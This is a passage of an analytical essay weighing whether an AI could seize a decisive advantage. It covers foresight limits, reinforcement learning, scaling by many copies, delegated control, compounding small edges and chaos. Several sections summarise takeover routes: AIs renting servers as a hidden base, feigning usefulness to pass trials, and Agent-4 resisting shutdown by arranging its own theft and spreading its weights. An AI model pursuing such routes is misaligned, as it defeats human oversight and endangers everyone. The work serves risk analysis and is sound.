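Barak and Edelman think an AI attempting takeover should be compared with humans who have AI of their own, rather than with the unaided humans it often faces in stories. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

The firms differ in who sets long-term goals. Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of stocks for next week. A plan to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Humans would lose control only if some powerful AIs had long-term goals and were so much more useful than all others, in several key fields, that anyone who relied on AIs with short-term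 goals would fall far behind.

In this thought experiment, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains them in terms of something the firm can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive would decide whether to do it. An AI chief executive would instead follow a strategy that has no short justification and whose individual steps make no measurable progress. A chess engine's queen sacrifice is like this, since the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm would benefit only if it followed the strategy blindly and kept following it.

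Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games, because each unpredictable event rules out many of the sequences of events they depend on. They also doubt that a corporate board would trust an AI so completely, since boards already disagree about how good human chief executives are. An AI could in principle earn that trust through a track record, but a strategy that takes ten years to play out yields only three results in thirty years, while an AI engineer can build a record in a week.

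The history of chess gives less reason to expect the human firm to keep up. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Their argument therefore depends on strategy being unlike chess, since they can't assume that people with good tools will always keep up.

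One reader of the essay also pointed out that an AI needs only one long plan that gives it a large advantage, so the essay would have to explain why no such plan exists. Another doubted that scientists and engineers have short-term goals while leaders have long-term ones. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, whereas many companies plan mostly for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election. These examples weaken the essay's division between occupations, but they weaken its claim about prediction less, because no rival changes a theorem while a mathematician is proving it.

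Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no physically possible computer could work out a realistic utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, because there are too many possible outcomes when many variables interact. Just 300 yes-or-no variables have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He thinks this rules out the scenario in which a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal calculates that it should seize power. But people face just as many possibilities and still make plans, because they ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen himself thinks that language models have absorbed a sense of what is relevant from human writing. So his argument, though strong against a planner that evaluates everything in advance, is weak against one that has learned what to ignore.

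Even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, an AI might win by other means. They accept that AI could surpass people at hacking and technology research, but regard this as engineering work that humans could also assign to AI. They are sceptical about social manipulation, since people are far more intelligent than dogs but struggle to talk one out of a bone. They hope short-term AI will help people defend against hacking by building many more systems with mathematically verified security. Their case depends on defenders having comparable tools and using them in time.

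### What the Swedish data can show

If foresight matters less in jobs with long horizons, people in those jobs should need less of the ability that cognitive tests measure. Barak and Edelman look for this pattern in a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, which used Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. The scores run from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

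| Occupation | Mean score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
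| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The average chief executive of a large firm scores higher on cognitive tests than about 80% of Swedish men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. Large firms pay their chief executives three times what doctors earn, so Barak and Edelman find it implausible that these firms would pass over cleverer candidates if hiring them improved results.

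AI Impacts replies that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful traits, such as charisma, would produce the same data. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on *n* independent traits, one of which is cognitive ability, and that boards hire from the top 1% on the total. Those hired would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 2.67/√*n* on each trait. With four traits that is 1.3, and with ten it is 0.84, almost exactly the figure for large firms. The average cognitive score could therefore be modest even if cognitive ability mattered as much as each of the other traits. An AI that was outstanding at all ten would be a better candidate than any human in the pool.

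The table also shows that scores among chief executives rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. This fits the theory badly, because a larger firm involves more people and probably longer plans. Doctors' high scores may partly reflect selection, since medical schools select for academic ability and company boards do not. And all these men fall within the ordinary human range, so the moderate differences between them are weak evidence about a system far outside it, just as comparing club chess players would not have shown how an engine would do against Kasparov.

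### Reinforcement learning since 2022

Part of Barak and Edelman's case concerned how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward that depends on the results, such as winning a game. Barak and Edelman wrote that this method had had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings, and they credited the most exciting advances to systems that learn from existing examples.

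That description is now out of date. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were prominent early examples. The method is now a standard part of training leading models, and AI agents can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours.

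The mathematical obstacle that Barak and Edelman described remains. If a system receives a reward only at the end of *H* steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with *H*. With a 90% chance of avoiding a dead end at each step, a system completes 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Developers can therefore make long tasks trainable by starting with a model that is already competent from learning from examples.

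Barak and Edelman also attributed AlphaZero's success to its ability to try a move, see the result and return to the same position. Programmers can reset software in much the same way, but nobody can reset a company, an election or a war. The essay was wrong about how far reinforcement learning would spread, but its explanation of why games were easy also fits the fields where the method has since succeeded.

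The new training methods also weaken another of its claims. People can rely on short-term AIs for help against a hostile system only if those AIs have no long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman argued that a system trained on one short task after another would not acquire such goals unless the goals also helped it do the tasks. They gave the example of an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write one faulty test, accepting a low score now to get easy high scores later. But its training rewards each task separately and so does not favour that sacrifice.

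Similarly, a language model could accept a few bad predictions at the start and then repeat the word "blah" forever, which would make its own text very easy to predict. GPT-3 did not do this, because its developers trained it to predict each next word of human writing rather than to maximise a total score over its own output. These arguments are reasonable for systems that learn one word or one small task at a time, but less reassuring for an agent whose developers reward it only at the end of a project lasting hours, since that training favours short-term sacrifices for later gains within the project. Even so, a goal that spans hours is very different from one that spans the years a takeover might need.

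### Power rather than intelligence

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" although both transformed the world. They argue that people should ask about power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today are biologically much like their ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and organisation let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do.

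On this view, AI is one more tool that adds to human power. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit, but they want to stop capability from turning into power, for instance by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and making its actions reversible. Many people who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on giving it good goals, because they assume that a sufficiently capable system will inevitably become powerful.

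The essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that games have misled people about how far AI can surpass humans. Machines dominate chess because it rewards very fast sequential calculation, which people are bad at, but few real tasks do. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow system and keep people in charge of the rest. In slides of the same title, Narayanan names three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits in chess, intrinsic limits in writing and knowledge limits in medical research. More computing power removes only the computational limits, and he maintains that most tasks are not like chess.

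In many other fields, Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people are already close to the "irreducible error", the part of the error that no forecaster or persuader could avoid because the events themselves are partly random. They make two specific predictions:

- **Forecasting:** AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They have in mind particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
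- **Persuasion:** AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the wording is open to some dispute, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience or poor calibration (stating probabilities that don't match how often things happen). The persuasion claim depends on the condition about self-interest. In one evaluation they discuss, some tests measured only whether people believed a claim after talking to an AI, and in others people stood to lose only a small sum, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. They say such tests may not show whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

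Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that forecasting needs only fairly simple computation, so a well-trained team with modest tools, rather than an unaided brain, can extract nearly all the predictive information in the available data. The remaining error is irreducible only for that data, and better polls would reduce it. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Alexander asks whether a mind better than a human one could exist, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it would do better than people who also have computers.

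Their thesis has limits that matter a great deal for a decisive strategic advantage. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics. They also rely heavily on the way organisations adopt technology. They expect organisations to quickly stop using a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to hurry, and to make any AI prove itself in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. An AI that was pretending to be reliable could pass those trials. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a system's internals and using other AIs to detect it. Their critics doubt that this would work against a system more capable than its examiners.

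### Why thinking has to wait for the world

In a 2008 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that slow experiments would limit even a superhuman AI. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, and criticised people who expected such an AI to cure ageing or master nuclear fusion almost at once. He said nobody could discover how cells age by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Scientists have to get them from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations are faster, but researchers must first check them against the real processes, which still take their usual time.

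Kelly agreed that AI would accelerate science. He objected to the idea of an instant leap, and his argument against it is good, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much faster science could go.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more detailed account in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He borrowed a question from economics, asking what else limits results once intelligence is plentiful and how much adding more would help. He listed five limits. Cells, animals and machines run at speeds that thought can't change. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but few new measurements to test them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits hold back technologies that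 already work. Finally, the laws of physics set limits that nothing can overcome.

Amodei nonetheless predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks the bottlenecks would strongly limit AI at first, but that it would then find ways around many of them, for example by designing better experiments or new laboratory methods, although physical laws would remain. So people who agree on the bottlenecks can still disagree about how fast change will come, depending on how many they think a capable system can work around.

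A tenfold acceleration could produce a decisive lead if only one side had it. After five years, that side would have made 50 years' progress at the old rate, putting it 45 years ahead of a rival without it. If rivals got similar AI a few months later, they would accelerate too, and the lead would stay at a few years' progress at the old rate. Amodei was writing about curing disease with the cooperation of hospitals and regulators, so his estimate does not carry over directly to an AI working against them.

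Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the bottlenecks that people create. They argue that much new knowledge will require experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, and that societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers expand these experiments rapidly. They compare AlphaZero, which took hours to teach itself chess, with self-driving cars, which went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement for over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. They also cite electricity, whose benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their factories around it.

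The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes how hard it is to learn about the real world from records. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which happens only after someone has spotted the illness. A cleverer designer might have noticed this mistake. But some knowledge in organisations is harder to obtain because nobody has written it down, so a newcomer has to learn it by working there.

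Some of these bottlenecks would not restrain an AI that was trying to take over. It would not need regulatory approval for a weapon, and it would not wait for factory owners to change their habits. But breaking the law would not make cells grow faster. Working in secret would also cut the AI off from many of the best laboratories and data, and a large programme of illegal experiments would be hard to hide. Much of the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore bears more on how soon AI will transform the economy than on whether an AI could seize power, while Kelly's argument applies to both questions.

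In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to unfold over decades. He and Kapoor say that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because it will be stopped by limits outside AI systems that a better technical design does not remove. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems do learn to improve themselves recursively.

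### What an agent can learn by thought alone

Benthall's model of prediction gives this argument a mathematical form. He represents an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

where H is a hypothesis, D is the data, P(H) is the agent's prior probability for the hypothesis and P(H | D) is its revised probability. Benthall treats hacking and social manipulation as partly matters of prediction, about computer networks and people respectively, so a limit on prediction would restrict them too.

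A drug trial illustrates the limit. Suppose that a compound has a 10% chance of working, and that a test comes out positive 80% of the time if it works and 20% if it doesn't. After one positive result, the probability that it works is

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

A superintelligence would correctly calculate a 31% chance that the compound works, while a careless researcher might look at the test's 80% accuracy and think it probably does. But if the test result and the prior contain everything the superintelligence knows, it can't improve on that estimate by thinking more and needs more test results. Two positive tests in a row bring the probability to 64%, three to 88% and four to 97%, and each test takes as long for a superintelligence as for anyone else.

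The agent could also run tests in parallel or design a better test, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. If the old test came out positive 4 times as often for compounds that work as for those that don't, and a new test did so 16 times as often, one positive result from the new test would be as strong evidence as two from the old. Benthall's argument allows for this, since he makes no general estimate of how hard data are to collect.

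The model also understates what thinking can do. It treats the agent's list of hypotheses and their prior probabilities as given, but scientists often make progress by thinking of a hypothesis that nobody had considered. Where data are plentiful but theories are poor, a better mind could learn a lot without new experiments. The limit Benthall describes applies once an agent has extracted most of what its data contain.

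More data do not always help either. Benthall points out that if an agent's data come from a biased sample, a correct update can make its predictions worse. For example, an AI that learned how people behave in emergencies from what they post online could be wrong about people who don't post, and it would need to observe them to correct the error. Benthall concludes that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

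## The view that an AI could take control without either premise

Some writers think the dispute over foresight and experiments matters less than it seems, because AI systems could gain control even if they were no cleverer than able people and didn't plan far ahead. This could happen because there are so many of them, because people hand them authority, or because a small edge adds up over thousands of decisions. Several of these writers expect people to lose control without any single AI winning a decisive strategic advantage, which is in some ways easier to defend than the claim that one AI would win it.

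### Better than the rivals, not perfect

An agent's absolute ability is how close it comes to the best possible performance, while its relative ability is how it compares with its competitors. Unpredictability limits absolute ability, but the limit is the same for everyone. For example, two companies may insure houses against hurricanes without either knowing where next year's storms will land. If one estimates the risk on each street slightly better, it can undercut the other on the safer houses and leave it with the riskier ones. After some years, the worse forecaster may go out of business.

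Relative ability is a good guide to outcomes only when competitors are competing for the same thing, such as money, votes or territory. It is a poor guide to whether an AI could build the new physical technology that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. If two laboratories try to build a molecular machine and neither knows enough, both will fail, even if one is more capable.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses relative ability to define when AI becomes dangerous. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. They would need the skills of leading executives, officers and statesmen, including predicting people, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over years while adjusting the plan as things change. Such an agent could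 be useless at much else, and could pay people to do tasks it can't, such as solving a Rubik's Cube.

One commenter imagined a small agent running on a laptop, with little money and goals that conflict with human interests, and assumed that humanity would survive it. The author replied that the definition covers resources as well as reasoning, so the laptop agent doesn't qualify. This reply answers the example but makes the threshold less useful as a warning, because an agent with the resources to rival the strongest human groups has already done much of what a takeover requires.

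Another commenter pointed out that people with AI help would be harder to beat, so the threshold might keep rising beyond the AI's abilities. The author accepted that this was possible but did not count on it, since an AI could copy most of the methods that make people stronger, with brain implants as an exception.

Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) and his summary of it, *Some conceptual highlights* (2018), use a lower threshold than decisive strategic advantage. They define a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe causes at least ten million deaths. An AI could have a major advantage without a decisive one if, for example, it started a pandemic but then lost to its human opponents. To gain a major advantage, an AI would need only what Sotala calls a crucial capability, such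 as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulation.

He also gives a reason for an AI to try to take over before it is ready. If two AIs could each take over given enough time, each risks losing to the other while it prepares, so even a slim chance of success now may look better than waiting. The damage from a failed attempt could weaken the institutions that have to contain the next one.

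Sotala calls these risks disjunctive because any one of several routes is enough for disaster. If four independent routes each had a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. But the routes are unlikely to be independent, since good computer security would obstruct most of them. Each route also has several steps that must all work.

### Numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that someone has built an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, but no better. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 arithmetic operations for training and 10^14 per second for running one copy:

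10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore use the computing power it spent on training to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies per machine, so Karnofsky thinks their number could reach billions.

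The number of copies changes in proportion to the inputs, so if each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would be 30 million. Amodei later estimated, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million of these would do the work of 10 to 100 million people if they never had to wait for the physical world.

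Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. Their main difficulty is that people can switch off servers, so they need a "headquarters" where they can safely run computers and factories. They might get people to rent property for them through persuasion, payment or threats, so that the headquarters would officially belong to humans. Or they might stay on a company's servers and pretend to do useful work. From either base, they would earn money, build weapons and recruit more allies until attacking them looked too harmful. Karnofsky thinks restricting the number of AIs would not remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could rent servers and multiply.

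None of this requires superhuman insight, and the AIs can learn by trial and error which allies and servers are safe. But in Bostrom's terms, 300 million cooperating human-level AIs might well be a collective superintelligence. Karnofsky has replaced brilliant thinking with an enormous amount of ordinary thinking, and his argument still depends on that thinking getting results in the physical world.

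Adding thinkers also brings diminishing returns when they share scarce equipment. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI company runs 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher at about 50 times human speed. Together they make progress in AI algorithms only about 50 times faster, because the company lacks the computing power to test all their ideas.

### Delegated control

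An AI would not need to seize control if people gave it control. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this could happen and rejects the usual picture of a single AI surprising its creators and quickly overpowering everyone.

The first part of his story doesn't depend on AI being hostile. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If they want to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, trial and error doesn't work as well, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Christiano expects machine learning to help people much more with goals they can measure than with goals they can't. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might find that discouraging reports works better than preventing crimes. People would correct such failures for a while, but the corrections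 would eventually become too complicated for them to work out without AI. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second part, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training would not remove them, because performing well in training helps them gain influence. Once deployed, they make themselves useful. The danger comes when society depends on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, after which the systems no longer gain by cooperating. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

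For most of this story, the systems can rely on feedback alone. They keep doing whatever gets approval, and they need to recognise a good moment to stop cooperating rather than predict it years ahead. Experiments and materials are no great obstacle either, since people build the factories and give the AI access to them. But the first part of the story need not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. People could lose control without any one agent gaining it, in which case Christiano has described a different kind of catastrophe from Bostrom's.

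People have several reasons to hand over authority to an AI. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) points out that the incentive to turn control over to AIs grows as they make up more of the economy. His later list also includes ethical convictions, confidence in an AI's values, and desperation, as when someone is close to death. An AI could even gain authority while officially confined. If it only advised a company but had never been wrong, employees might not risk their jobs by ignoring its advice.

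Such a decision separates the two endings of *AI 2027*. Researchers at the leading company, OpenBrain, find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. In one ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and gives politicians and generals excellent advice. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

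Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the political part of their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That supports the view that an AI could gain much of its control through people delegating power to it. However, Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human and can identify what evidence would make the committee stop it, so the scenario as a whole is closer to Bostrom's than to Christiano's.

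### Small advantages that add up

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 independent bets of equal size at even odds and wins each with probability 52%. It should win 520 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 15.8

The agent needs 501 wins to finish ahead. That is a little more than one standard deviation below the average, so it finishes ahead about 89% of the time, breaks even about 1% of the time and loses money about 10% of the time. An edge too small to notice in a single bet makes an overall profit fairly reliable, although the agent still can't predict any particular result.

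The profit is small, since 520 wins and 480 losses leave the agent only 40 stakes ahead. To become powerful, the agent has to reinvest its winnings. If it bets 4% of its money each time, which gives the fastest long-run growth at these odds, it will typically have 2.2 times its starting money after 1,000 bets and about 3,000 times after 10,000. Betting 20% each time would typically leave it with almost nothing, even though every bet is in its favour. No real agent could keep growing at this rate, because it would run out of people able to take the other side of its bets.

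The arithmetic depends on the bets being numerous and independent, and on the edge lasting.

| Conditions | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent bets at 52% | 89% |
| The whole amount on one bet | 52% |
| 1,000 bets, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two | 65% |
| 1,000 bets, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two | 55% |
| Opponents remove the edge after 200 bets | 59% |
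| Opponents reduce the agent's chances to 49% after 200 bets | 39% |

Even a small correlation can make a large number of bets much riskier. With *n* bets and a correlation of *ρ* between any two, the variance of the total is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if they were independent. At *ρ* = 0.01, 1,000 bets have about 11 times the variance, and spreading money across them reduces risk only as much as spreading it across about 91 independent bets. A fund that makes a thousand different trades may have this problem if most of them lose money when interest rates rise.

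Many copies of an AI can place bets at the same time, so it would not need years to place a thousand. But copies of the same model share its mistakes, so their bets are likely to be correlated.

Advertising and short-term trading suit the agent best because they offer many small decisions with quick results. The critical moves in a takeover, such as the agent stealing its own weights or openly defying a government, are few and large, and opponents react to them. Accumulated advantages could provide resources for such a move and improve its odds, but it would still be one large decision rather than many small ones.

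### What the view still needs

Each route drops the strong form of both premises but keeps something of the weak form.

| Route | What the AI still has to predict | What thinking still has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Which actions people will notice, and which allies will keep quiet | Earn enough to obtain servers, property and equipment |
| Delegated control | What its users will approve of next | Be useful enough that people supply the rest |
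| Small advantages | Outcomes slightly better than rivals who face the same uncertainty | Decide many repeated contests whose winnings carry over |

Delegation is the least demanding route, because an AI that people trust to run a power grid doesn't have to work out how to capture one. But delegation depends on people's choices, while the other routes could go ahead against their wishes.

Most of what Barak and Edelman say about long-range strategy therefore doesn't count against this view, because a system can gain power through short tasks that people judge on their merits. Their point that people will have AI tools too is a stronger objection, because if human rivals get the same forecasts from systems they control, the 52% goes back to 50%.

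### How the routes could fail

Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a test that exposes one will probably expose the others, and a security patch that stops one will stop them all. A plan is also harder to keep secret when more copies know about it. Suppose each of 300 million copies has a one-in-a-billion chance per day of giving the plan away. The chance that at least one does so is 26% in a day and 88% within a week. Telling fewer copies would lower this risk, but it would also leave fewer copies able to help with the plan.

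Karnofsky expects some AIs to get caught, but doubts that this would be enough to make the world stop using AI. He compares this to a revolution, which has warning signs but where people go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success. The comparison is fair about timing, but governments also detect and break up many conspiracies, and an AI developer can examine the inside of a suspect system in ways that no government can examine a rebel. Shared weaknesses are dangerous for people as well, since in Christiano's worst case many systems fail together.

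Coordination would also be difficult. 300 million copies would form about 4.5 × 10^16 possible pairs, so they would need some kind of hierarchy, with the delays and misunderstandings common in large organisations. Karnofsky offers little detail on this, but suggests that AIs could open email accounts and write to one another. Copies would have some advantages over human employees, since they start with the same knowledge and skills. It is less clear that they would share a goal, because each might care about its own task. Christiano's scenario avoids most of this difficulty. In a bank run, depositors don't need to agree on a plan, because each of them sees the same queue and wants to withdraw before the money runs out. AI systems could likewise stop cooperating at the same time because the same crisis had changed what each stood to gain.

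People can also take authority back, as OpenBrain does in one ending of *AI 2027*. This is easiest when other suppliers offer alternatives and someone still knows how to do the work without the system. A hospital that has kept its paper procedures can switch off a faulty scheduling program the same afternoon. Taking authority back is much harder when the replacement would come from the same developer, or when the system also runs the monitoring that should reveal its faults. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that very rapid progress would leave institutions little time for deliberation and slow trial and error. So the objection is strong if delegation builds up over decades, but weaker if most of it happens within a year or two.

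The remaining objection is that other AIs might defend people. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments doesn't help if their AIs would rather cooperate with each other than with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same. Sotala describes AIs that strike early for fear of a rival, which suggests that cooperation between AIs isn't guaranteed. But people could still suffer badly in a conflict between AIs that don't care about them.

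*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario written with the help of the team behind *AI 2027*, describes a case where one AI does take the human side. Three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development. Agent-4 resists its shutdown by letting Chinese hackers steal it. It then spreads its weights online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen begin to use it. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally gain access to weapons, but they estimate only a 10% chance that a takeover would succeed, partly because the United States has Elara-3, a strong AI that is loyal to its developers.

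The AIs bargain instead. People and Elara-3 keep the Earth and a quarter of the resources of space, while the other two systems get the rest. The 10% figure is invented for the story, so it isn't evidence of the real odds, but the story shows how a rival could prevent a takeover without restoring full human control. It also assumes that aligning AI with its developers' intentions is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, it might have joined the other two.

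## Whether chaos limits control as well as prediction

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially while its motion stays within bounds. This can happen without any randomness. The usual illustration is the butterfly effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it by comparing two worlds that are identical except for one butterfly in Argentina. Three weeks later, a tornado hits Texas in the world with the butterfly but not in the other.

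Chaos matters to the argument about AI because it seems to set a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intellect could calculate the whole future from the forces and positions of the present. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) replies that even if exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system does not give approximate knowledge of its future. The paper's critics mostly accept this, but they deny that an agent has to foresee what a system will do in order to get what it wants from it.

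### How quickly a forecast fails

Suppose two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance between them after time *t* is roughly

d(t) = δ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which a small initial error grows. Strictly, λ is the average growth rate over a very long time for a vanishingly small error. The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

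A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the predictability horizon, after which the forecast is no better than the long-run average.

The initial error appears only inside the logarithm, so measuring more precisely extends the horizon slowly. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount, 2.3/λ.

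Chaos also matters only if errors grow quickly compared with the length of the plan. The slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in predicting it are unlikely to grow noticeably in less than 100,000 years. Chaos that slow would not affect plans for the next decade.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) works out the limit for a simplified game. The table is flat and frictionless, with three disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gap between any two is L = 5 cm. The ball bounces between the disks without losing speed, and the player wants to keep it there for as long as possible.

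The error grows at each bounce as follows:

1. The ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance *b* from its centre. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
2. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance *db* further out, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ).
3. Each ball rebounds at the angle at which it arrived, so the two new directions differ by 2dθ.
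4. The balls travel at least L to the next disk, so they arrive at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this distance is at least (2L/R) × db.

With these measurements, 2L/R = 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and the Lyapunov exponent is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. In twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

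| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm (about the width of a hair) | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 21.9 |

Going from a micrometre to an atom takes ten thousand times more precision and adds fewer than six bounces.

Heninger treats the size of an atom as the limit in principle on how precisely a ball's starting position can be known, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes its velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle would allow a starting error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ m, which is the last row of the table, though the vibration of the atoms in the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. The correction barely weakens his argument,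 because ten million times more precision adds only ten more bounces to the forecast.

A small advantage in foresight can still decide a contest, as in the example of the two hurricane insurers. Suppose people can measure the ball's position to within a micrometre and an AI to within a nanometre. The AI can then predict about ten bounces ahead, and the people about six. Neither could predict the thirtieth bounce, but if they bet on where the ball would be after eight, the AI would know to within half a millimetre and the people would be guessing.

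### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

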